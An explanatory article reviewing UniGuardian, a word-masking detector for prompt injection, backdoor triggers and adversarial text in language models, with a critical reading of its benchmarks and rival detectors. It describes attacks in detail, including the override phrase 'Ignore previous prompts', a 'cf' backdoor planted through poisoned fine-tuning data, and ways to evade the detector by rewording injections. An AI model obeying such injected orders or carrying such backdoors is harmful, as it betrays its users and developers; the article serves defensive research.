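# UniGuardian: detecting prompt injection, backdoor triggers and adversarial text by masking words

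## Three kinds of attack and the detectors that existed before 2025

UniGuardian is a method for detecting attacks on large language models (LLMs), the programs that generate text in chatbots and coding assistants. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology, Tufts University, the University of Rochester and the chipmaker NVIDIA developed it. *UniGuardian* (Lin, Lao and colleagues, 2025) presented it as the first single defence against prompt injection, backdoor attacks and adversarial text, which earlier detectors had mostly handled separately. The method hides a few words of a prompt at a time and flags the prompt if the model's output changes by an unusual amount. It needs no training. A 2026 revision of the paper narrowed the claim, saying that UniGuardian is, to the researchers' knowledge, the first training-free detector to cover all three, and that it covers only attacks that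 succeed in steering the model.

A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. In each of the three attacks, some piece of that text pushes the model towards an output the attacker chose. Lin and colleagues call that piece the trigger and the whole class prompt trigger attacks.

### The three attacks

Prompt injection is possible because applications combine a developer's instruction with outside material, such as an email or a web page, and give the model both as one text. An attacker who can write in the outside material can therefore add an instruction. In their tests, Lin and colleagues appended "Ignore previous prompts", followed by an order to print a letter apologising for being unable to handle the case. If the attack works, a model asked to check a text message for spam prints the apology instead.

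The attacker needs no access to the model. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, give the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV that an employer's software will screen. They tested several styles of injection on GPT-4, across 49 pairings of an original task with an injected one. Adding the new task at the end, without an "ignore" phrase, produced an average score of 0.62 out of 1 on the attacker's task. First adding a fake answer to the original task, to make that task look finished, raised the score to 0.70. Larger models tended to be easier to hijack, and Liu and colleagues suspect this is because larger models follow instructions better.

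Prompt injection remains an open problem. In August 2026, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranked it as the top risk of LLM applications for the third year running, although recorded incidents alone would not have put it in the top ten (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel said the underlying difficulty is that models process instructions and outside data as a single sequence, with no reliable boundary between them (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

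A backdoor attack starts earlier, during training. Lin and colleagues built one from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions with answers. They picked 5% of the examples at random, inserted a trigger, the meaningless word "cf", somewhere in each, and replaced the answer with a fixed apology. They then fine-tuned (further trained) one of Meta's Llama models on the altered collection. The finished model apologised whenever "cf" appeared in a prompt. This attacker must control the training data or the model itself, and someone must then get the trigger into a prompt. Such an attack is plausible because many organisations use models that others have trained. *RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a malicious supplier of a spam filter who can get spam past it by adding one word. Backdoors can also survive further training on clean data.

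An adversarial text attack requires control of only the prompt. Lin and colleagues take a sentence from a film review, "They handles the mix of verbal jokes and slapstick well", which the model labels as positive. Adding "#Disappointed" to the end flips the label to negative. The example is debatable, because a human reader might also take the tag as evidence of what the reviewer felt. In clearer cases, a search program tries strings of odd characters until one makes the model misbehave. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) estimate in *SmoothLLM* that GCG, a well-known attack of this kind, needs about 256,000 queries to produce a single string.

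GCG is usually used for jailbreaking, a term that overlaps with these three. A jailbreak gets a model to carry out an unsafe request that it would otherwise refuse. Liu and colleagues distinguish this from prompt injection, in which the attacker swaps one task for another and the new task may be harmless in itself. A filter that looks for dangerous content would therefore miss an injected request for a letter of apology.

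### Logits, loss and two measures of accuracy

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. If the vocabulary held only "good", "bad" and "film", with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so an answer of k tokens comes with k rows of logits, each with one logit for every token in the vocabulary.

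Loss measures how poorly a model predicts a given piece of text. For a target answer with tokens y₁ to yₖ it is

loss = −(1/k) × [log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + … + log p(yₖ)],

where each p is the probability of that token given the prompt and the tokens before it. In the toy vocabulary, the one-word answer "good" has a loss of 0.41 and "film" a loss of 2.41. A successful attack gives the attacker's intended output a low loss. A backdoor attacker lowers it by changing the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, while someone using injection or adversarial text can only search for better wording. Perplexity, which several older detectors use, is e raised to the loss of a text. Fluent text has low perplexity and a stray "cf" pushes it up.

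Most detectors give each prompt a score, and two measures summarise how well the scores separate attacked prompts from clean ones. The first, auROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. If three attacked prompts score 9, 7 and 3 and three clean ones score 5, 2 and 1, the attacked prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, and the auROC is 0.89.

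The second measure, auPRC, is the area under a curve of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) against recall (the share of attacks that the detector flags). As the threshold moves down through the same six scores, the detector catches the three attacks at precisions of 1, 1 and 0.75, which average to an auPRC of 0.92. A detector that guesses at random would score about the share of attacked prompts in the test, which is often about a half.

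Neither measure depends on a threshold, but anyone running a detector must still choose one. For a detector that outputs only yes or no, auROC is the average of the share of attacks it catches and the share of clean prompts it lets through. A detector that flags every prompt therefore scores 0.5, even though it catches every attack.

### Earlier detectors

The idea of altering an input to check for an attack is older than LLMs. Lin and colleagues trace it to 2018 work on images, in which Shixin Tian, Guolei Yang and Ying Cai transformed a picture and checked how sensitive the classifier was to the change. STRIP, a 2019 method, applied a similar idea to backdoors by making several altered copies of an input and checking how much the predictions vary. A backdoored classifier keeps giving the attacker's label as long as the trigger survives, so unusually steady predictions suggest that the input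 is poisoned. But random alterations sometimes destroy the trigger, and the input then looks clean. When Yang and colleagues tested STRIP on text with a single trigger word or sentence in each input, it missed between 1% and 88% of poisoned inputs, depending on the dataset and the attack.

*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) looks for triggers in the text alone, without using the model under attack. Because a trigger usually reads badly, as in "I really love cf this 3D movie," ONION deletes each word in turn and measures how far the sentence's perplexity falls under GPT-2, a small language model. If the fall exceeds a threshold, it removes the word before the classifier sees the text. Across three datasets and five backdoor attacks, this cut the attack success rate by 56 percentage points on average and lowered accuracy on clean text by about one point. ONION also removed some ordinary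 words, such as "screen" in a review where it also deleted the trigger "mn".

ONION is much worse at detecting fluent triggers. When the trigger was a whole sentence, Qi and colleagues found that it reduced attack success by only 22 to 63 percentage points. In Yang and colleagues' stricter comparison, with thresholds set to reject about 1% of clean inputs, ONION missed 94% to 100% of inputs with sentence triggers. Injected instructions are fluent too, and a simpler perplexity filter that scores the whole text at once missed 77% to 100% of them in Liu and colleagues' tests.

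RAP, Yang and colleagues' own method, also relies on the steadiness of backdoored predictions, but it tests for it with a specially trained word. The defender picks a rare word and adjusts its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. Training continues until adding the word to a clean input lowers the probability of a chosen label, such as "positive", by at least a set amount, for instance 0.1. Adding the same word to a poisoned input barely changes the probability, because the trigger keeps it high. At run time the classifier processes each input with and without the rare word, and the defender flags the input if the probability drops too little. In 14 of 15 tests RAP missed less than 1.4% of poisoned inputs, and in the other it missed 9.7%.

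These strong results depend on the setting. RAP needs a classifier, a label to protect, a set of clean examples and the ability to alter the model's embeddings. A chatbot that writes free text has no single label whose probability can be monitored, and Lin and colleagues note that the training takes a lot of compute at the scale of an LLM. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might train a model so that the perturbation affects its output similarly on clean and poisoned inputs.

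SmoothLLM relies on a finding by Robey and colleagues that the character strings behind GCG jailbreaks stop working after small changes. It makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a few per cent of the characters in each, and collects the model's answers. A separate check decides whether each answer counts as a jailbreak, and SmoothLLM returns one of the answers that agree with the majority vote. With two copies and a tenth of the characters replaced, GCG's success rate against Vicuna, an open chatbot, fell from 98% to 13.9%. With more than six copies, it fell below 1%.

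SmoothLLM was less effective against jailbreaks written in ordinary sentences. It only halved the success rate of one such attack, PAIR, on Vicuna and GPT-4. Scrambling characters also degrades normal answers. At one setting, it lowered Llama 2's accuracy on a common-sense test from 76.7% to 70.3%. The larger obstacle to using SmoothLLM as a general detector is its jailbreak check. Robey and colleagues leave the check's design open and mention several options, including a second model as judge. The released code, which Lin and colleagues ran, searches the answers for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". Finding these phrases is a reasonable sign that a jailbreak has failed, but the check works poorly for attacks meant to flip a label, and worse for attacks meant to produce an apology.

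Guard models check text without altering it. Meta's Llama Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian are language models fine-tuned to classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, and OpenAI offers a moderation service with a similar purpose. Llama Guard and Granite Guardian use a fixed list of harm categories. They can recognise a request for bomb-making instructions, but an attack that leaks a developer's instructions or flips a sentiment label may not match any category. This limitation applies less to Meta's Prompt-Guard, a small classifier trained on attacks, but it too can only generalise from the kinds of attack in its training data.

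The simplest option is to ask an LLM whether a prompt is an attack. Liu and colleagues had the model answer yes or no to whether it would allow a prompt to reach a "superintelligent AI chatbot". GPT-4 missed none of the injections in their main test, but it also rejected between 15% and 93% of the clean inputs, depending on the task. At 93%, its auROC would be about 0.54, hardly better than flagging every input.

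A variant called known-answer detection tells the model to repeat a secret string while ignoring the text that follows. If the string doesn't appear, something in the text has probably overridden the instruction. This was the best detector in Liu and colleagues' comparison, missing at most 12% of the main attack and flagging at most 7% of clean inputs. But it missed up to 86% of some simpler injections when the original task was correcting grammar. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested existing defences on more varied prompts and on attacks designed to get around them, and found the defences less successful than their inventors had reported.

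Earlier detectors also altered a prompt and observed the effect, and ONION also tried to find the words that matter. STRIP and RAP depend on a classifier's labels, and SmoothLLM depends on a definition of a bad answer. UniGuardian instead works from the model's logits, so it needs no labels, list of harms or clean training examples. It makes copies of the prompt, replaces a few randomly chosen words in each with a mask token, and measures how far this moves the logits at each token of the model's answer to the original prompt. It then standardises these measurements, expressing each copy's score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. The highest becomes the prompt's suspicion score, and UniGuardian flags the prompt if that score exceeds a threshold. The defender must be able to read the model's logits, so the method cannot be used with models that return only text.

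## The first tests and how to read the comparison with other detectors

Lin and colleagues first tested UniGuardian on four models with public weights: Microsoft's Phi 3.5 mini (about 3 billion parameters), Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion and 70 billion), and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (32 billion). The 2026 revision repeated the February 2025 figures for UniGuardian and added results for RAP and SmoothLLM.

### The planted attacks and the filter

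Two of the six datasets already contained attacks. Prompt Injections, from the software company deepset, has 116 test prompts, and Jailbreak has 262. The other four contain ordinary text: 1,821 sentences from film reviews (SST2), 660 open-ended questions (Open Question), 558 text messages (SMS Spam) and 612 short texts expressing joy or sadness (Emotion).

For prompt injection, the researchers randomly picked half the items in SST2, Open Question and SMS Spam and appended the order to print a letter of apology. With the two ready-made collections, this gave five datasets for each of the four models, or 20 tests.

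For backdoors they used only the 8B Llama. They trained four copies to answer a trigger with a refusal beginning "I'm sorry, but I'm unable to answer this question". The trigger was "cf" for two copies and the phrase "I watched 3D movies" for the other two. For each trigger, they trained one copy by adjusting all the model's parameters and the other with LoRA, which takes less computation because it trains only a small number of added parameters. Testing the four models on three datasets gave 12 tests.

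Each adversarial text attack appended one of 13 tags, such as "#Happy" or ":(", chosen to contradict the text. Fewer than 1% of these attacks worked on the small models, or on the Open Question and SMS Spam datasets. The tests therefore cover only four model-dataset pairs, the 32B and 70B models each on SST2 and Emotion.

Before scoring, Lin and colleagues discarded the attacks that had failed. Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model, judged most of the outputs. For the planted injections and backdoors, it checked only whether the output contained "sorry" or an apology. Prompt Injections and Jailbreak have no fixed target output, so for those it judged whether each prompt had achieved its aim. A tag counted as successful if the victim model (the one under attack) gave different labels with and without it.

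This filter fits the method because a failed attack doesn't change the model's behaviour, so UniGuardian has nothing to detect. But a defender may also want to know about failed attempts. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* describes a later classifier that labels any explicit attempt to override instructions as malicious, however unlikely it is to succeed. Lin and colleagues don't report how many attacks their filter removed.

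The published figures also make it unclear whether the filter was applied to every detector. A detector that gives every prompt the same verdict has an auPRC equal to the share of attacks in the test. On Prompt Injections, the larger Llama Guard has an auROC of exactly 0.5 and an auPRC of 0.5172 with both the 3B and 32B victim models. An auPRC of 0.5172 matches the share of attacks in the whole test file, which has 60 attacks among 116 prompts. Either every attack succeeded against both models, or Llama Guard's score includes failed attacks. If UniGuardian's score leaves them out, as the paper describes, the two detectors were tested on different prompts.

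### Results

The table gives the average auROC for each type of attack, with the lowest and highest results in brackets. LLM-based detection means asking a language model whether it would let the prompt through.

| Attack | UniGuardian | LLM-based detection | SmoothLLM | RAP | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (20 tests) | 0.82 (0.749–0.895) | 0.73 (0.577–0.874) | 0.70 (0.488–0.860) | 0.51 (0.417–0.605) | 0.59 (0.321–0.789) |
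| Backdoors (12 tests) | 0.98 (0.936–0.999) | 0.90 (0.755–0.963) | 0.74 (0.580–0.991) | 0.68 (0.498–0.925) | 0.20 (0.129–0.285) |
| Adversarial tags (4 tests) | 0.78 (0.753–0.812) | 0.62 (0.558–0.677) | 0.50 (0.495–0.503) | out of memory | 0.74 (0.662–0.784) |

RAP also ran out of memory on the two larger models in the injection tests, so its figure there covers only ten tests.

In the 2026 revision, Lin and colleagues write that UniGuardian "consistently achieves the highest auROC and auPRC" on prompt injection. Of the 20 prompt injection comparisons, it has the highest auROC in 17 and the highest auPRC in 15. The claim does hold for the backdoor and tag tests. SmoothLLM has a higher auROC on SST2 with the 3B model (0.860 against 0.805) and on Open Question with the 8B model (0.856 against 0.845), and LLM-based detection has a higher auROC on Jailbreak with the 70B model (0.844 against 0.829).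 SmoothLLM has the highest auPRC in all five comparisons where UniGuardian does not. The February 2025 table did not include SmoothLLM, and in it UniGuardian trailed only in the Jailbreak comparison.

Four of UniGuardian's 17 leads are smaller than 0.01, and the paper gives no error margins. The Prompt Injections dataset has only 60 attacks and 56 clean prompts. By a standard approximation, an auROC of 0.76 on a dataset of that size has a standard error of about 0.04. UniGuardian leads LLM-based detection on this dataset by only 0.03 and 0.04 with the two larger models.

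UniGuardian's average of 0.82 on prompt injection means that a random clean prompt scores higher than a random attacked one almost one time in five. Its weakest dataset was Prompt Injections, at 0.75 to 0.77. In *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025), the security firm HiddenLayer puts this dataset in its "use with caution" group and notes that the attacks mainly try to provoke politically biased speech. If a prompt only asks for a biased opinion, the request itself is the attack, and there is no separate trigger to mask.

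### Were the other detectors fairly tested?

The two Llama Guard models scored between 0.46 and 0.59 on prompt injection, close to guessing. As Lin and colleagues themselves explained in 2025, most of the planted attacks make the model apologise or refuse, and guard models aren't designed to flag an apology as unsafe. The scores are good evidence that a harm classifier misses attacks with harmless goals, but weak evidence that UniGuardian would beat the same classifier on attacks meant to produce dangerous text.

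Granite Guardian's backdoor results are far below the 0.5 that guessing would produce, because it rates the clean prompts as riskier than the attacked ones. The likely reason is that the planted output is a refusal, which is about the safest answer a model can give. Reversing its lowest result, 0.129, would give 0.871. A defender could only reverse the scores this way by knowing in advance that the attacker wanted a refusal, but the figure indicates how easy the planted output is to recognise. Even checking whether the output contains an apology, as the judge model was asked to do, would by construction catch every planted injection and backdoor that passed the filter. UniGuardian worked without this information about the output, which a real defender would usually lack too.

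SmoothLLM's code treats stock apologies as signs of a failed jailbreak, so it should classify a successful planted attack as harmless. Yet it scored above 0.5 in every test with a planted apology, and 0.96 to 0.99 on one of the backdoored models. Lin and colleagues describe it as flagging prompts whose altered copies produce inconsistent answers. Such a rule could detect an apology that appears in the answers to only some of the copies. SmoothLLM scored 0.50 on the tags, which produce no apology.

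Yes-or-no detectors have a different disadvantage. Their auROC is just their balanced accuracy, the average of their true positive and true negative rates at one fixed threshold, while UniGuardian's auROC measures how well its scores separate attacked from clean prompts across all thresholds. The revision acknowledges this. If the scores of attacked and clean prompts followed two normal curves of equal width, UniGuardian's average auROC of 0.82 on prompt injection would correspond to a balanced accuracy of about 0.74 at the best threshold, close to LLM-based detection's average of 0.73. Suspicion scores are more skewed than normal curves, so this estimate is rough, but the table probably exaggerates the gap between the two methods. On backdoors, the same conversion turns UniGuardian's 0.98 into 0.93, still above LLM-based detection's 0.90.

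The backdoor may account for part of that 0.90. The paper does not specify which model gives the verdict in LLM-based detection. If it was the backdoored model, a "cf" in the prompt under review would have triggered the planted refusal instead of a verdict, and Lin and colleagues count any answer other than "yes" as a detection.

Meta's Prompt-Guard scored 0.5000 in ten of its 13 tests, which is what a detector scores when it gives every prompt the same label. Lin and colleagues ran it without further training. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* describes this as appropriate where the risk is high and some false alarms are tolerable. The model had a separate "injection" label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally. Meta dropped that label from the next version because its aim was "too broad to be useful".

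RAP's results are hard to interpret. With "cf" as the trigger, it did well on the LoRA model (0.78 to 0.92) and poorly on the fully trained one (0.52 to 0.62), but with the longer trigger it did better on the fully trained model. One difficulty is that RAP protects classifier labels, and a chatbot's refusal is not one. ONION scored only 0.58 to 0.71 on "cf", although it matched UniGuardian on the 8B model in a later test that used the same trigger in maths problems.

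### The effect of prompt length

The planted injections also make the attacked prompts longer than the clean ones, and length alone may raise UniGuardian's score. UniGuardian makes masked copies of each prompt, two per word by default, and uses the highest standardised score among them as the suspicion score. A longer prompt has more copies, so it has more chances of a high score even if it is clean.

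For n independent scores from a normal distribution, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate the expected maximum as

(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

This gives about 2.3 for 60 copies and 3.5 for 2,500. Lin and colleagues use 1,235 as a representative prompt length for Jailbreak, which means 2,470 copies, so a clean prompt of that length could be expected to reach 3.5 by chance. The thresholds that gave the best accuracy on Jailbreak were not much higher, at 4.02 for the 32B model and 4.27 for the 70B model.

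A ten-word film review from SST2 shows roughly how much prompt length alone could affect the auROC. The question before the review has 15 words and the injected order has 17, so the clean prompt has 25 words and 50 copies, while the attacked prompt has 42 words and 84 copies. If the injection had no effect on the model and all 134 scores came from the same distribution, every copy would be equally likely to have the highest score. The attacked prompt would then have the higher maximum with a probability of 84/134, which gives an auROC of 0.63. UniGuardian achieved 0.78 to 0.81 on SST2.

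The true effect could be larger or smaller, because copies of the same prompt share most of their words, so their scores are not independent, and because UniGuardian standardises each prompt's scores separately. The paper's description of this standardisation seems incomplete. When n scores are standardised by their own mean and standard deviation, none can exceed the square root of n − 1. Lin and colleagues report suspicion scores above 20 for tags, which would require at least 401 copies, and above 4,000 for backdoors, which would require at least 16 million. Their program must standardise in some other way, perhaps by leaving extreme copies out of the average.

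ONION's results are another hint that length matters. It scored 0.19 to 0.33 on prompt injection, so it rated the attacked prompts as less suspicious than the clean ones. A plausible reason is that deleting a single word changes the perplexity of a long text less than that of a short one. If its scores were reversed, they would be 0.67 to 0.81, and close to UniGuardian's on SST2 and SMS Spam. The planted order makes attacked prompts longer, and so does the way deepset made some of the examples in Prompt Injections, by stacking legitimate and injected prompts together.

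The backdoor tests are the best evidence against this objection. The trigger "cf" adds one word to a prompt, and "I watched 3D movies" adds four. For the same film review, length alone would give an auROC of 0.51 with "cf" and 0.54 with the longer trigger, while UniGuardian scored at least 0.94 with both. A tag also adds only one word, and the tag results were 0.75 to 0.81. Masking therefore does reveal triggers, but it is unclear how much of the prompt-injection result comes from length. Adding a harmless 17-word sentence to the clean prompts would help answer that, but Lin and colleagues report no such control.

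### Why backdoors are the easiest case

Lin and colleagues attribute the near-perfect backdoor scores to the attacker having trained the model. In these tests, the model was trained five times over on about 2,600 poisoned examples to give one fixed refusal whenever the trigger appeared. Masking the trigger, "cf", removes the only cause of the refusal, so the model is again more likely to give an ordinary answer. The change is probably largest at the first few tokens, because UniGuardian feeds the original answer to every masked copy token by token. After "I'm sorry, but I'm unable", even an unattacked model would be likely to continue with a refusal.

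An injected order is harder to disable by masking. In the 42-word prompt above, UniGuardian hides about three words per copy, and an order to print a letter of apology still makes sense without "user" or "case". The model returns to its original task only if the masking hides words the order depends on.

Tags are difficult for another reason. A tag is a single word and easy to mask, but other words can matter just as much. Masking "well" in a clean review can change how the model interprets it, so clean prompts produce high scores too. The revision acknowledges that masking words essential to the task can change a model's behaviour when there is no attack.

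Other detectors also do well on backdoors. *ConfGuard* (2025) describes a method that checks how confident the model is in each token of its answer. In one set of tests on a Qwen model, it caught 97.8% to 99.5% of backdoored prompts across five kinds of attack and falsely flagged fewer than 7% of clean ones. High scores on this task are therefore partly due to how rigid the planted behaviour is. All 12 of the first backdoor tests used the same complete refusal, whereas a backdoor that only slanted a summary or changed one figure in a long answer would shift the logits at fewer tokens.

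## The 2026 revision: harder attacks, running cost and newer detectors

Lin and colleagues finished the revision in May 2026 or later, since it cites a preprint from that month, and had posted it by 1 October. They name no journal or conference, and *Huawei Lin*, an online bibliography of the first author's work up to 2025, lists UniGuardian only as a preprint. In the revision, they added RAP and SmoothLLM to the main tables and ran four more tests.

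### The added tests

The table gives auROC for UniGuardian and for the best other detector in each test.

| Test | Victim model | UniGuardian | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems with "cf" | 8B | 0.934 | 0.934 (ONION) |
| Maths problems with "cf" | 70B | 0.959 | 0.832 (ONION) |
| Two backdoor words | 8B | 0.984–0.998 | 0.57–0.68 (ONION or RAP) |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 3B to 70B | 0.962–0.993 | 0.63–0.76 (Granite Guardian) |
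| Reworded harmful requests | 8B | 0.669 | 0.812 (LLM-based detection) |

The maths problems come from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The researchers injected a rule telling the model to refuse any question containing "cf", then inserted "cf" at a random point in the question. Maths is a good check on false alarms because hiding a price or quantity in a clean problem can also change the whole answer. UniGuardian still separated the clean questions from those containing "cf" well. Lin and colleagues don't specify whether the clean questions also came with the rule. If they did, the two groups differ by only one word, so prompt length cannot explain the result.

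The design suits the method because a single word triggers the attack. For this test, the researchers also hid each word individually instead of in random groups, so one copy was certain to lack the trigger. ONION uses only the text, so its score probably dropped from 0.934 to 0.832 between the two victim models because filtering for successful attacks left different questions in each test.

The two-word test used an 8B Llama with a backdoor that either "cf" or "bb" could activate. A third of the attacked prompts contained both, so hiding only one trigger should leave the attack working. A prompt with a ten-word film review, its question and both triggers has 27 words, so UniGuardian makes 54 copies and hides two or three words in each. In at least 60% of such prompts, no copy would hide both triggers. If UniGuardian did no better than chance on those prompts, its auROC would be about 0.9.

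UniGuardian scored 0.995 on the film reviews, so hiding one of the two triggers must usually shift the logits noticeably even when the model still gives the planted answer. Standardisation may help, because ordinary words probably have little influence on a planted answer, which makes even a modest shift stand out among the copies. The comparison leaves out LLM-based detection and SmoothLLM, which came closest to UniGuardian in the first backdoor tests. Lin and colleagues also tried three or more triggers, but considered such backdoors impractical because they lowered the model's accuracy on maths problems from about 68% to below 56%.

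The result on human-written jailbreaks is harder to believe. These prompts come from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, and are coherent prose with no planted word. They should be hard for UniGuardian to detect, but it scored higher on them than on the Jailbreak dataset, where it reached 0.83 to 0.87. Lin and colleagues conclude that the method generalises to natural jailbreaks, but they don't state where the clean prompts came from, and this part of HarmBench contains only attacks.

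That omission matters because human-written jailbreaks are often long role-play scripts. The calculation used for the planted injections implies that a 500-word jailbreak would score higher than a 20-word clean request 96% of the time, even if masking revealed nothing.

The other detectors' results are odd as well. LLM-based detection scored 0.55 here, but 0.81 on the reworded requests. The clean prompts may have been the same harmful requests without the jailbreak text. A detector of harmful content would then flag both groups and score about 0.5, and the clean prompts would also be much shorter than the attacks. This is a guess, but until the clean prompts are known, the HarmBench scores are weak evidence that UniGuardian detects natural jailbreaks.

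### Why rewording defeats the method

The last test used AdvPrompter, a language model trained to reword openly harmful requests so that a victim model is more likely to comply. UniGuardian's auROC fell to 0.669, while LLM-based detection scored 0.812. The lead of LLM-based detection is probably larger than these scores suggest, because it gives only yes-or-no verdicts. UniGuardian's 0.669 would correspond to a balanced accuracy of about 0.62 by the rough conversion used for the first tests.

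UniGuardian's performance falls on reworded harmful requests because it needs a few words to matter much more than the rest. In these requests, the intent is spread across the whole prompt, and there is no original task for the model to return to when words are hidden. Hiding three words leaves a slightly damaged version of the same request, which the model answers in much the same way. The copies therefore get similar scores, as they do for a clean prompt. Detection is easier for a model that judges the request by its meaning because, as Lin and colleagues point out, the reworded prompts still state what is being requested.

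The researchers write in their conclusion that UniGuardian still outperforms ONION, Llama Guard and Granite Guardian under this attack. That is correct, but it leaves out the detector that beat UniGuardian. In the limitations section, they acknowledge that large-scale rewording weakens the signal and that prompts rewritten entirely in another style are outside the method's scope. For such cases, they recommend adding a content classifier such as Llama Guard or Granite Guardian. Both scored between 0.50 and 0.55 on the reworded requests, so on this evidence, asking a language model would be the better addition.

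Lin and colleagues call the attack adaptive, but AdvPrompter learned to get harmful answers from the victim model, and they don't describe training it to lower UniGuardian's suspicion score. An attacker who could see that score might do better, for instance by repeating an injected order in different words so that no single group of words is essential. *PIArena*, which presents a platform for testing defences against prompt injection, includes an attack that uses a defence's feedback to improve its prompts. It also notes that many defences first reported as effective later proved weak on other datasets and attacks.

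### Running cost

Lin and colleagues timed the detectors, in seconds per prompt, on a server with four A100 graphics processors. The single-forward strategy, which runs the prompt and its masked copies as one batch while the model writes its answer, made UniGuardian 2.5 to 8 times faster.

| Detector | 32B, Prompt Injections | 32B, Jailbreak | 70B, Prompt Injections | 70B, Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
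| UniGuardian, single-forward | 7.31 | 3.95 | 15.07 | 7.96 |
| UniGuardian, without it | 18.36 | 31.47 | 43.19 | 30.94 |
| LLM-based detection | 7.48 | 3.49 | 15.31 | 4.79 |
| SmoothLLM | 17.49 | 29.93 | 39.35 | 28.73 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 3.86 | 0.83 | 3.74 | 1.17 |

UniGuardian took two to seven times as long as Llama Guard. The comparison is probably a little unfair to UniGuardian, because its time seems to include writing the answer, which the application needs anyway. Llama Guard's time probably doesn't include this, since it hardly changes with the size of the victim model. Lin and colleagues don't report how long the victim model takes to answer without a detector, which would show how much delay UniGuardian adds.

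The Jailbreak times are also hard to reconcile with the default settings. At the representative length of 1,235 words, UniGuardian would process 2,471 versions of each prompt, or about 3 million words. A 32B model needs roughly 64 billion arithmetic operations per token, so processing them would take four A100s about two and a half minutes at top speed, but the reported time is 3.95 seconds. The timed runs may have used fewer versions, or 1,235 may be a number of characters, not words. If it is characters, a typical prompt would have about 400 versions, and the highest score expected by chance for a clean Jailbreak prompt would be closer to 3.0 than 3.5.

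Running the copies together saves time, but Lin and colleagues state that their timings don't establish any fall in total computation or peak memory. If the hardware can hold B sequences at once, n copies and the original need (n + 1)/B groups, rounded up, for every token of the answer. A 25-word prompt with 50 copies needs four groups when B is 16. On a busy server, the copies would take up places that could have gone to other users' requests.

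A defender can save computation by making fewer copies, at the risk of missing the trigger. Lin and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one copy hides at least one of k trigger words as

1 − (1 − m/L)^(nk),

where L is the prompt's length and m the number of words hidden in each copy. For a prompt of length 118 with a one-word trigger and four words hidden in each copy, the default of two copies per word gives a chance of 99.97%. One copy for every five words costs a tenth as much and gives 55%. The formula assumes that hiding any trigger word stops the attack, which is not true of the two-word backdoor.

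### Thresholds and access

The suspicion-score thresholds that gave the best accuracy were just over 4 on Jailbreak, but 6.95 and 5.95 for tags on film reviews. Lin and colleagues found these values using the test data and don't offer them as general settings. A defender doesn't know which attack to expect, so they can't choose a separate threshold for each type.

Lin and colleagues propose setting the threshold from clean prompts alone. The defender scores a representative set, chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate and sets the threshold at the matching quantile of the scores. With 1,000 clean prompts and a target of 1%, the threshold is the score that only ten of them exceed. The defender then checks the false-alarm rate on separate data. They do not report testing this procedure.

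Prompt length is likely to complicate setting a threshold. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, ran into this problem with DeFuse, a detector that scores a document in overlapping 15-word windows and keeps the highest score. If each of N windows independently has a probability p of a false alarm, the whole document has a false-alarm probability of 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 1% and 402 windows, that is 98%. In their tests at a fixed threshold, false alarms rose from 6% of 20-word documents to 100% of 2,000-word ones, and they concluded that longer documents need their own thresholds. UniGuardian also keeps the highest of many scores, so a threshold set on short questions would probably flag too many long documents.

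Because the method needs logits, Lin and colleagues intend it for companies that run the model. An organisation that hosts a model with public weights could also use it. Lin and colleagues tested it mainly on English datasets and large standard transformer models, and don't know how well it works on other languages or other kinds of model.

### Newer detectors

Other recent detectors need less access to the victim model. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) detects jailbreaks and "hijacking", which largely means prompt injection. It makes several altered versions of an input, has the victim model answer each one, and flags the input if the answers differ too much. UniGuardian uses the same idea, but JailGuard compares the text of the answers instead of their logits, so it works with a model that returns only text. It also handles images.

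Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on 11,000 items, covering 15 kinds of attack that had succeeded against GPT-3.5 or MiniGPT-4, a model that accepts images. It classified 86% of text inputs and 83% of image inputs correctly. Accuracy on clean inputs was above 80%, so it could still flag almost one clean prompt in five. JailGuard uses far fewer copies of each input than UniGuardian, and reducing them from eight to four lowered accuracy only slightly. But the model must write a separate answer to each copy. Zhang and colleagues also advise tuning the settings for each victim model.

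PIGuard is a trained classifier that reads the incoming text without using the victim model. Li, Liu and colleagues (*PIGuard*, 2025) built it to reduce false alarms caused by words that are common in attacks. They wrote 339 harmless prompts containing such words, and the accuracy of existing guard models dropped to about 60% on them. PIGuard's training reduces this bias, and the model beat the best earlier one by 30.4% on their measure. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports the same problem in models trained to resist attacks, where inserting one attack-like token into harmless text increased false refusals by up to 50%.

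UniGuardian isn't trained on examples of attacks, so it should not acquire this bias. It could still raise false alarms on the same prompts, because masking a word like "ignore" in "ignore the spelling mistakes and summarise this letter" may change the answer a lot. Lin and colleagues don't report a test on prompts of this kind.

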